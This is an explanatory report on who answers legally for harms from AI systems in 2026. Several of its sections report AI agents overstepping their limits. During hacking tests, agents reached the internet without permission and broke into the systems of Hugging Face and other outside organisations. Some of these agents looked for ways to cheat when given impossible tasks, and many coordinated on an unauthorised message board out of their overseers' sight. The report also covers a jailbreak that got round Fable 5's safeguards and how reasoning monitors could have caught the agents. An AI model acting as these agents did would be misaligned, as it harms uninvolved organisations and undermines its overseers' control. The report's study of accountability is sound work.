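The haulage firm never accepted the developer's terms, so the clause under which the bank takes the agent as it is cannot stop the firm from suing the developer for negligence. That claim would be difficult, because the firm would need evidence about the filter, and many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. A claim against the bank would be easier, because the bank's agent deleted the records and its employee exposed the password. If the firm wins against the bank, the clause may prevent the bank from recovering any of the cost from the developer.

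| Regime | Party | Duty | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Manage risks, document, enable oversight, report incidents | Putting a high-risk system on the market, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Operator | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, keep logs | Using a high-risk system, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer | Document the model, and test for and reduce any systemic risks | Putting a model on the market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
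| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, or a firm that substantially modifies the product | Compensate without proof of fault | A defect that injures a person or damages private property or data |
| Law Commission proposal (not law) | Producers and some others in the supply chain | Compensate without proof of fault | A defect in a product, including software |
| US negligence law | Developer or operator | Take reasonable care | Harm caused by carelessness |
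| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Defend the claim without blaming the AI's autonomy | A lawsuit over harm from AI |
| California and New York frontier laws | Large developers | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Developing a frontier model |
| US hacking law after *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The person who accesses, in that case the user | Stay out of computers without authorisation | Intentional access |
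| Hawley-Murphy bill (not law) | Operator | Answer for hacking by its agent | Knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage |
| Hawley-Murphy bill (not law) | Developer | Install reasonable safeguards | Knowing, or having reason to know, that the agent can hack |
| Typical commercial terms | Customer | Check outputs and bear losses above the cap | Accepting the terms |

### Who experts think should be responsible

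AI experts place more responsibility on developers than these commercial terms do. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds and can revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

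The experts' median ratings were 4 to 5 for developers of general-purpose AI on nearly every risk, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies on most. The ratings were mostly 2 to 3 for people affected by AI without necessarily using it, such as consumers and employees. The experts considered this group and AI users the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in the result, because the companies best placed to reduce the risks compete with one another and don't bear most of the harm.

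Several experts argued that it is more effective to prevent harm at its source. One compared developers to social media platforms, which are a better point of intervention than the individuals who share false information. Saeri and colleagues add that for the most severe harms, precautions by operators and users would come too late or be too small. This reasoning is persuasive for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but less so for the password in the bank's shared folder, which the developer could not have removed.

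The ratings don't show who the experts think should pay compensation. The study's definition of responsibility combined the obligation to act, the ability to act and the causal contribution to the harm, and these can belong to different parties. The risks were also broad categories, such as cyberattacks and false information, whereas a court has to rule on one accident at a time.

The Product Liability Directive, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and the state frontier laws are all close to the experts' view of developers. The law is much further from one expert's view that governance actors have even more responsibility than private companies, since none of the laws in the table makes a regulator compensate people it failed to protect.

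Liability law also does little about some of the risks that the experts rated as most severe, including the concentration of power in a few organisations and competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. Neither is a defect in a particular product, and any one person would struggle to prove a loss from them. Reducing those risks depends mainly on regulation, which may be one reason the experts gave governments such a high rating.

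## Does restricting access to a model shift responsibility for it?

Most AI laws and contracts apply whether or not a developer restricts its model. But a restriction can change who should answer for a harm, because it changes who had the power, information and means to prevent it. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI released models to the public with their strongest hacking capabilities blocked, and gave vetted users a version with fewer limits. For 18 days in June, the US government also decided who could use two of Anthropic's models.

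### Five restrictions and who controls them

The main restrictions include identity vetting, trusted-access programmes and limits on an agent's tools and network access. Developers also use refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, and classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. A developer can withhold the weights, the model's trained parameters, so that customers can use the model only on servers that the developer or its partners run.

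| Restriction | Who can change it | Who can see misuse | What the operator can still do | Where responsibility points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifiers | Developer | Developer, from the requests it checks or stores | Choose the task, check the results, report failures | Developer for gaps, operator for how it uses the answers |
| Identity vetting | Developer | Developer sees the application, but not the applicant's intentions | Tell the truth, protect its accounts | Developer for careless checks, operator for false statements and lost passwords |
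| Trusted-access programme | Developer, sometimes with the government | Developer sees the requests, but only the user may know if the target agreed | Do riskier work, within the approved uses | User for the choice of target, developer for selection and monitoring |
| Tool and network permissions | Mostly the operator | Operator, from its own logs | Widen, narrow or withdraw them | Operator |
| Withholding the weights | Developer, until it releases them | Developer while it hosts the model, then only whoever runs a copy | Nothing beyond the service until release, then almost anything | Developer for the decision to release, operator for what it does with a copy |

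The last column applies the argument from control, and a court may reach a different answer. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) defends the general principle. Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, points out that a coding agent's model can write a database command, but whether the command can run depends on the agent's tools and permissions and on the access that the computer, network and database allow. He compares this to road safety, where each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision: manufacturers certify their cars, drivers have to pass a test, and a bar can lose its licence.

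The principle is easy to apply to tool permissions, because one party sets them and keeps the logs. It is hardest to apply to trusted access, where the developer decides how dangerous the tool is and the user decides what to use it on.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two differ in their safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competitor's model. If a classifier detected one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

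Working with the US government, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to the members of Project Glasswing, a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies. It also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

The release therefore relied on the classifiers to keep the public version from behaving like the restricted one. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and did not find one. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first round of testing, and Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch them.

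Anthropic began keeping business customers' prompts and the models' answers for 30 days on every platform that offers Covered Models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It uses automated systems to check the stored data for harmful content. In Reed and colleagues' account of the AI supply chain, developers rarely learn how customers use their models, but a developer that stores every prompt for a month can less easily claim not to know.

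Anthropic has since loosened the policy. Some customers can temporarily use the public models for their own internal work without Anthropic keeping any data, and Anthropic is introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring records in cloud storage they control. Companies with trade secrets have good reasons to want this. But if Anthropic keeps no record of a customer's prompts, it has less information to investigate an attack, and the customer's own logs matter more.

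### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The public version refuses much of this work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and later investigation are left to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

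OpenAI first gave the full cybersecurity features to a small group of "alpha testers" and planned to extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI chose the testers well.

OpenAI also restricts what Astra does on its own initiative. A set of classifiers reads the model's reasoning and stops actions that look unauthorised. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the software may then ask the user to review the action before the model continues. If another company's software is calling the model directly, the task stops.

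Asking the user to review an action can shift some of the responsibility to them, because they become the last person to approve it. That is fair if the screen explains what the model was about to do and why the monitor flagged it. But Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse. Users who see many false alarms may learn to click through them, as hospital staff did with their overrides.

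### What vetted users promise

OpenAI publishes the contract for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme with the application form. The copy does not mention Astra, and the alpha testers may have agreed to different terms. A customer that joins makes these promises:

- The information in its application is true, and it will tell OpenAI about any material change.
- It will use the model only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work.
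- Only its own staff will have access, and it won't share or resell that access without written consent.
- It is responsible for everything that happens under its approved accounts and keys, and will report any suspected misuse immediately.
- It will cover OpenAI's losses if a third party successfully claims compensation for use that broke these terms.

There is no limit on what a customer can owe under the last promise. OpenAI's standard terms cap what each side can owe the other, but the programme's contract removes the customer's cap and does not mention OpenAI's. Government bodies are exempt if the law prevents them from making the promise. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund, or take any other action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion".

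Suppose a thief steals an access key from a vetted security firm and uses it to hack into a hospital's network. The hospital sues OpenAI and wins €2 million. On the plain wording of the contract, the firm would owe OpenAI the whole €2 million plus legal fees, even if it pays only €40,000 a year for the service.

The outcome is less clear if the firm keeps to its approved work and the model attacks the wrong computer by mistake. The firm did not intend to break the terms, but the terms prohibit unauthorised access and make the customer responsible for all activity under its keys. OpenAI could argue that the firm must pay, and the firm could reply that OpenAI built the model and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page written for the earlier GPT-5.5, also makes users responsible for staying within their approved scope, but it does not discuss what happens if the model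 leaves that scope by itself.

Anthropic's equivalent has had three tiers since October 2026, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations that show evidence of such work | Up to 75 |
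| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

Every tier prohibits extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. An organisation that applies for Red Team Access must state that it checks its staff's backgrounds, controls their devices and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. If it tests its own systems, it must also confirm that someone with authority over them approves each test in advance. A firm that wants to use the model for its own customers needs separate approval for each service and must name a company officer who signs off on it.

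Anthropic normally requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data, though organisations with an exemption can use the programme without this. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An approval email that a customer posted online in September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), gave access only for the uses described in the application, subject to "ongoing monitoring". Anthropic still blocked some tools after approval, including servers for directing hacked computers.

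Under both programmes, the user makes promises about purpose, permission and security, while the developer can monitor use and stop it. The user knows whether they have permission to attack a system, which neither company can tell from a prompt alone. But the developer can compare requests from thousands of accounts and may notice a stolen key before its owner does.

### Does control over access create a duty to use it well?

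A developer that decides who can use a dangerous tool, and can withdraw it at any time, is in a good position to prevent harm. On the argument from control, it should therefore be responsible for giving access to the wrong people, failing to monitor them and reacting too slowly. The common law similarly requires some people who volunteer protection they had no duty to offer to provide it with reasonable care once others rely on it.

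Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, describe what restricting access well would involve. They found that developers' decisions about access were often improvised, opaque and based on little evidence. For example, OpenAI's safety framework mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for deciding whom to trust. Developers may also gain customers by giving access too freely.

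They proposed that each developer publish a Responsible Access Policy with at least three parts. The developer would test what a model can do under different kinds of access, since a person who can retrain a model may get more out of it than one who can only chat with it. The developer would also assess the skills, resources and likely aims of different groups of users, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking each group's access.

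Anthropic's tiers partly meet this standard, because the company tells applicants what evidence they need and which work each tier allows. But both companies can withdraw access at their own discretion, which commits them to little in advance. A developer needs to act quickly if an account starts attacking a hospital, but a policy could allow immediate suspension and still require the developer to give reasons afterwards.

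The main reply is that this duty could be too burdensome for developers. A classifier cannot detect a user's intentions, and the same request may come from a defender or a thief. If developers had to pay for every attack that got past their safeguards, they might refuse most security work. Kembery and Reed accept that excessive restrictions also do harm, for instance by delaying safety research and concentrating power over AI in fewer hands. Defenders who lose access would have trouble claiming compensation from a developer whose contract lets it deny them access.

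This reply is a good reason to limit the duty to reasonable care, but not to abandon it. A developer that approved a firm after checking its registration and testing credentials has a much better defence than one that approved anybody with a company email address. The duty would have more effect if outsiders could check how the developer makes these decisions.

### Does vetting move responsibility to the user?

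Under the second argument, the user bears most of the responsibility. Vetted users have asked for a more dangerous tool, explained how they will use it and promised not to misuse it. They also choose the target and know whether its owner has given permission. If a security firm lies about its work and attacks a competitor, it is hard to see why the developer should answer for the crime.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton compares Anthropic's vetting with the checks banks make on their customers. Helton wonders whether its purpose is safety or protection from liability if somebody uses the model in an attack. The terms do not settle this, since the same checks could serve both purposes.

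A comparison with banks is a useful reply to the argument. A money launderer commits the crime, but a regulator can still fine the bank for opening the account without proper checks or ignoring suspicious payments. Similarly, a developer could remain accountable for how it selects and monitors its users even after they have accepted responsibility for what they do.

Vetted users also cannot control some of the risks. A security firm cannot inspect Astra's training or change its monitoring system. If the model breaks into a stranger's network while carrying out a properly authorised task, making the firm bear the whole loss would hold it accountable for risks it could not control. The firm would still answer for its own mistakes, such as failing to block the model's access to other networks.

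A promise to pay is also limited by the assets of whoever makes it. A small consultancy with €100,000 in assets can sign the same unlimited promise as a large company, but it could cover only a twentieth of the hospital's €2 million. The developer would have to pay the rest, or the hospital would not recover it if it had sued only the consultancy. Developers could reduce this problem by requiring insurance for the riskiest work as part of vetting.

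### Does this reward developers who keep less control?

If developers answer for whatever they control, they can reduce their liability by controlling less. One way is to stop keeping logs, although the legal standard could be what a developer would have found with reasonable effort. A more drastic way is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer see what people do with it or take it back.

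The earlier example of the developer's lock, which cost 60,000 and cut the expected harm from 200,000 to 50,000, shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose that publishing the weights would let users remove the lock:

| Developer's choice | Expected harm to others | Developer's cost if it answers only for what it still controls | Developer's cost if it also answers for the release |
|---|---|---|---|
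| Host the model with the lock | 50,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| Publish the weights | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |

Under the narrower rule, the developer saves 110,000 by publishing the weights, while the expected harm to others rises by 150,000. Under the broader rule, it would publish them only if publishing were worth at least 90,000 more to it than hosting the model. This objection partly applies to the EU's "manufacturer's control" test, because the test removes some defences only while the manufacturer can still change or update the product.

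The counterargument is that publishing the weights is itself a use of control, and for some risks the developer's last. Buytaert accepts this even though he favours open weights. He would hold the developer responsible for testing the model and deciding to release it, the site that distributes it for stating where the files came from, the product builder for permissions, and the user for deliberate misuse. Kembery and Reed advise developers to be especially careful about granting access they cannot later withdraw.

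Holding developers responsible for a release is harder in practice. The victim would have to show that the release made a difference, and the developer could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used another model. Several firms may also have altered the model before the harm occurred. A rule that made the original developer pay for all the harm could end the publication of useful models. The table above leaves out the benefits of these models, which let organisations run AI on their own computers without depending on a few large companies.

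Buytaert would therefore let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with other tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one eventually would. His test is about when to prohibit a release, so it leaves open who should pay for the less serious harms of a permitted one.

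### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government took over the decision about who could use them. It sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security but did not explain the concern in any detail.

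Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes the order as an export control that the Commerce Department imposed by private letter. The order required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national used either model. An analysis in the National Law Review calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

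Other accounts gave the reason. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave it the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Its researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

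The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Some of its own employees were foreign nationals and lost access too. Anthropic now checks identity documents for applicants to its cybersecurity programme, a much smaller task than checking every user of a public model. It accepts driving licences, which often do not show the holder's nationality.

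On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, came back first because the government could approve its users one by one, while Fable 5 had to wait for a technical fix.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report and says the classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time. The company also says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

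### The government's case and the company's

The government's best argument rests on how Anthropic designed the release. Only the safeguards separated Fable from Mythos, so a technique that defeated them completely would have given everyone a tool that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for the public. The warning came from a large technology company that knew the models well. The government could also lift a suspension later, but an attack on a power grid may do permanent damage.

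Anthropic denied that the technique had achieved this, saying it amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. It argued that if a government withdrew models over jailbreaks this narrow, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can prevent such jailbreaks. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

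Outsiders cannot fully test either case, because Anthropic made the comparison with other models itself and the government has not published its evidence. The government accepted a fix aimed at one technique, which fits Anthropic's description of a narrow problem. But officials may have known much less on 12 June than they did two weeks later, and a temporary order can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small.

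If Anthropic is right about the technique, the new classifier did little to improve safety. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company accepted this drawback to get its product back on the market, and the burden now falls partly on its users.

Part of the disagreement was about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone acts. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the technique in Amazon's report would score very low on the first measure. A shared scale would make decisions more predictable, but the companies writing the first version have models to sell.

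### Who bore the cost, and who answers now

Anthropic lost the use of its two newest products for nearly three weeks, as did customers around the world, including Americans whom the order did not cover. Security teams in Project Glasswing could not use Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners on the day the government lifted the order.

Businesses that had built the models into their own software also had to find every place where that software might call them. The National Law Review's analysis warned that a company could break export rules if a foreign employee reached a controlled model indirectly, for example through a sales tool. These companies had no part in the dispute and had little way of knowing which models their suppliers were using.

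Nobody in the published accounts took responsibility for the remaining risk. Ghaffary and Eastland quote a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recording Anthropic's pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for later models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the company agreed to report malicious activity and that the department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

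In Bovens's terms, this makes Anthropic more accountable to the government, which can now ask questions and impose consequences. It does not determine who would compensate the victims if somebody used Fable in an attack. Anthropic could tell a court that the government had examined the model. Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" it. But such an approval doesn't by itself remove a developer's liability, just as the FAA's certificate didn't remove Boeing's.

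The government is less exposed to legal challenge. It could withdraw the models and demand information from the company, and its own researchers had tested the safeguards. But victims who sued it for approving a model carelessly would probably lose, given the immunity that protected the aviation and nuclear regulators. A private letter without detailed reasons also gives customers very little to challenge. The government therefore seems to have had control without being accountable for how it used it, at least when it decided to let the models return.

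The same problem arises when officials choose the users. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit an early release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. Gold reports that OpenAI agreed but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Critics asked how officials decided whom to trust. If one of those partners had misused the model, OpenAI could have said that the government had approved that partner, and the government would probably have been immune.

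### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Nathaniel Moran and Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced a bill that would give the government a specific power to shut down dangerous AI systems. Nairametrics, a Nigerian business news site, reports that they were responding mainly to OpenAI's admission that its models had broken into another company's systems. Lieu also mentioned Mythos and Fable.

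Lieu said AI companies have no legal duty to keep a way to shut down their systems. The bill would also make them report incidents and failures to the government. Officials' responses could range from slowing a system down to shutting it off.

This would correct some of what went wrong in June. Export controls regulate who receives a technology, so the government had to address its concern about a jailbreak by banning foreigners' access, and Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone. A power designed for AI could apply to the dangerous feature instead. An order under it might have blocked Fable's answers about software flaws while leaving the rest of the model running. Incident reports could also give officials more evidence than a single company's findings.

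A clear power to shut systems down would make it harder for the government to claim that a danger was outside its control. But the provisions that Nairametrics describes do not hold officials accountable for using the power badly or failing to use it, or specify who would pay for a mistaken shutdown. The power would work much better on models that run on a developer's servers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot shut down their copies, even if the government orders it to.

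## Who was held to account when AI agents exceeded their limits in 2026?

The best-documented failures of 2026 happened during safety tests, for which developers had switched off many of their safeguards. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The year's access programmes limit what customers can do with a model, but in these tests either the developer or an outside evaluator was running the models.

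### OpenAI's test and the attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, data and code. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private collections of code.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in its own research environment, mostly with an experimental model it did not intend to release. It left out the safeguards it adds to its public products to measure what the model could do without them. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet, but this containment failed.

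Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The test's designers had inadvertently given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for a way to cheat. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

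OpenAI was also the party that should have been watching the agents. Its staff had several chances to stop them:

| Date in 2026 | What people found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp that the agents were communicating |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
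| 5 July | OpenAI found that an intruder had taken over an internal service | It shut the service down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the agents | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |
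| 21 July | OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack | It disclosed this publicly |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and disclosed it five days before OpenAI admitted its part. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had software that could have caught the agents sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already used monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and flag misconduct. They covered many training runs and most internal programming work, but not this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in July might have done worse, because the company has since improved them with the benefit of hindsight.

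Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Different people there each had part of the information. Something similar happened at Babcock & Wilcox before the Three Mile Island accident, when an engineer's warning got lost between two departments.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests in which its more capable models use tools. After a severe alert, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Such rules might have changed the decision of 27 June.

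OpenAI alone controlled the test. It had the power, the means and most of the information needed to limit this risk, and could have obtained the missing information by turning on a monitor it already owned. If OpenAI does not answer for the attack, this will be a clear case of control without accountability.

### What the independent investigation covered

The investigation by METR and Redwood is good evidence about the agents' behaviour. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered their questions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

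The report is much weaker evidence about OpenAI. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the week when OpenAI found out what its agents had done. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

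The researchers also admit to a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They write that this affected some of their decisions during drafting, though they stand by their findings. In Bovens's terms, they could ask questions and pass judgement on the agents, but they could not impose consequences on OpenAI.

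### The tests that Irregular ran

Control was more divided in the other tests. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI had all used Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States, to test their models' hacking abilities. In tests Irregular oversaw, models from all four companies reached the internet and broke into outside systems. These incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

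After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each at a different organisation. Anthropic later reported four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, and said a wider search of its records had found no others as serious. The models had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional network. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, which turned out to be false, so they attacked real systems as part of the exercise.

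Anthropic called the cause of the incidents a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which implies that both contributed. The wording evidently mattered, because Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction attributing the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. According to ComplexDiscovery, Anthropic also classed the incidents as an operational failure, not a failure of the models' alignment.

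Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also changed that company's internal systems. Google was the last of the four to disclose an incident, about seven weeks after the first.

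Irregular's explanation became more frank over time. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledged that internet access had been "unintentionally made available" in a few of its tests. The company also stressed that the models had not made a sophisticated escape, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said that Irregular had not set up the isolation controls as intended and that the models had not defeated them, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

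Lahav also said Irregular had solved the problem on the day everything happened. He presumably meant the day the company learned of it, since Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April. He has given few technical details, so outsiders cannot check whether one mistake explains every case.

It is not entirely clear who warned whom. BTW Media reports that Anthropic notified Irregular, but *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's claim that it told all four developers in late July that a single issue had affected them. Both could be true, if Anthropic's discovery led Irregular to warn its other clients. In August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any further clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The public heard about the issue from one company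 at a time, whereas in aviation a fault shared by several airlines would go to a regulator that could warn them all.

The outside evaluator in the bank example could change only its own findings. Irregular had far more control because it ran the test environment. But BTW Media reports that Anthropic set the targets, and Anthropic also supplied the models without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic could have checked the isolation before the tests began, and it could have found the incidents months earlier by reviewing its records, as it eventually did.

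The companies shared control, so the argument from control would make each answer for the part it could limit. A victim might find it hard to hold them to that, because a developer could argue that Irregular was an independent contractor. The victim would reply that the developer had been careless in failing to check. Irregular has raised $80 million from investors, which would cover a modest claim but not a serious accident at a hospital or a bank.

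### The Australian Medicare portal

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The Australian case concerns a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the incident only after a delay, and a parliamentary hearing took it up in October.

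The delay is a separate failure from the intrusion. Hugging Face could change its passwords and repair its servers because it had noticed the attack. A government that hasn't noticed an attack can't secure its system or warn the people whose records are in it. Until it learns of the attack, only the developer can limit further harm, which it can do by telling the government.

A parliamentary hearing fits Bovens's definition of a forum better than a company's blog post does, because members can press for answers in public. But a hearing cannot order compensation, and a foreign parliament has limited power over how an American company runs its tests.

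In 2026, OpenAI and other AI companies often reported incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework promising to lean towards disclosure even when unsure how significant an incident was. The promise is useful, but OpenAI wrote the framework and decides how to apply it.

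### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he did not want to go to court, although the company looks like an ideal claimant. It knew about the attack and had its own evidence, and OpenAI had publicly admitted that its agents were involved.

The Russian-language article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) summarises a CNN interview in which Hugging Face's CEO explained why he was not suing OpenAI. He said he valued cooperation in AI more than conflict, and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish to fight long lawsuits against the largest developers. He asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on better defences, and said the two companies were having good talks. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI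 hack*, he also wanted OpenAI to publish complete records of what the models had done.

This may well be sensible for Hugging Face. The public would also learn more from complete records than from the private settlements that ended most of the Boeing cases. But OpenAI is not obliged to agree to either request. Delangue himself said that existing law should hold companies accountable for such mistakes, and private liability law can do that only if somebody brings a claim.

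In the earlier example, a lock cost the developer 60,000 and prevented 150,000 of expected harm. If victims bring successful claims for only 30% of that harm, the lock saves the developer just 45,000 in expected payments, so the developer leaves it out. The lock is worth buying only if victims recover more than 40% of their losses. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding more than three times the loss in successful cases, but someone would still have to sue.

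Victims will probably bring few claims, for several reasons. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them. Small companies may be reluctant to sue a large developer if they depend on its products or goodwill. Many incidents will also cause less damage than a lawsuit would cost, even if the total damage across all victims is large.

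Criminal law is not an obvious substitute, because computer-crime statutes generally require intent, and Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Hawley-Murphy bill would make it easier to hold a developer accountable for leaving out reasonable safeguards, but it has not become law.

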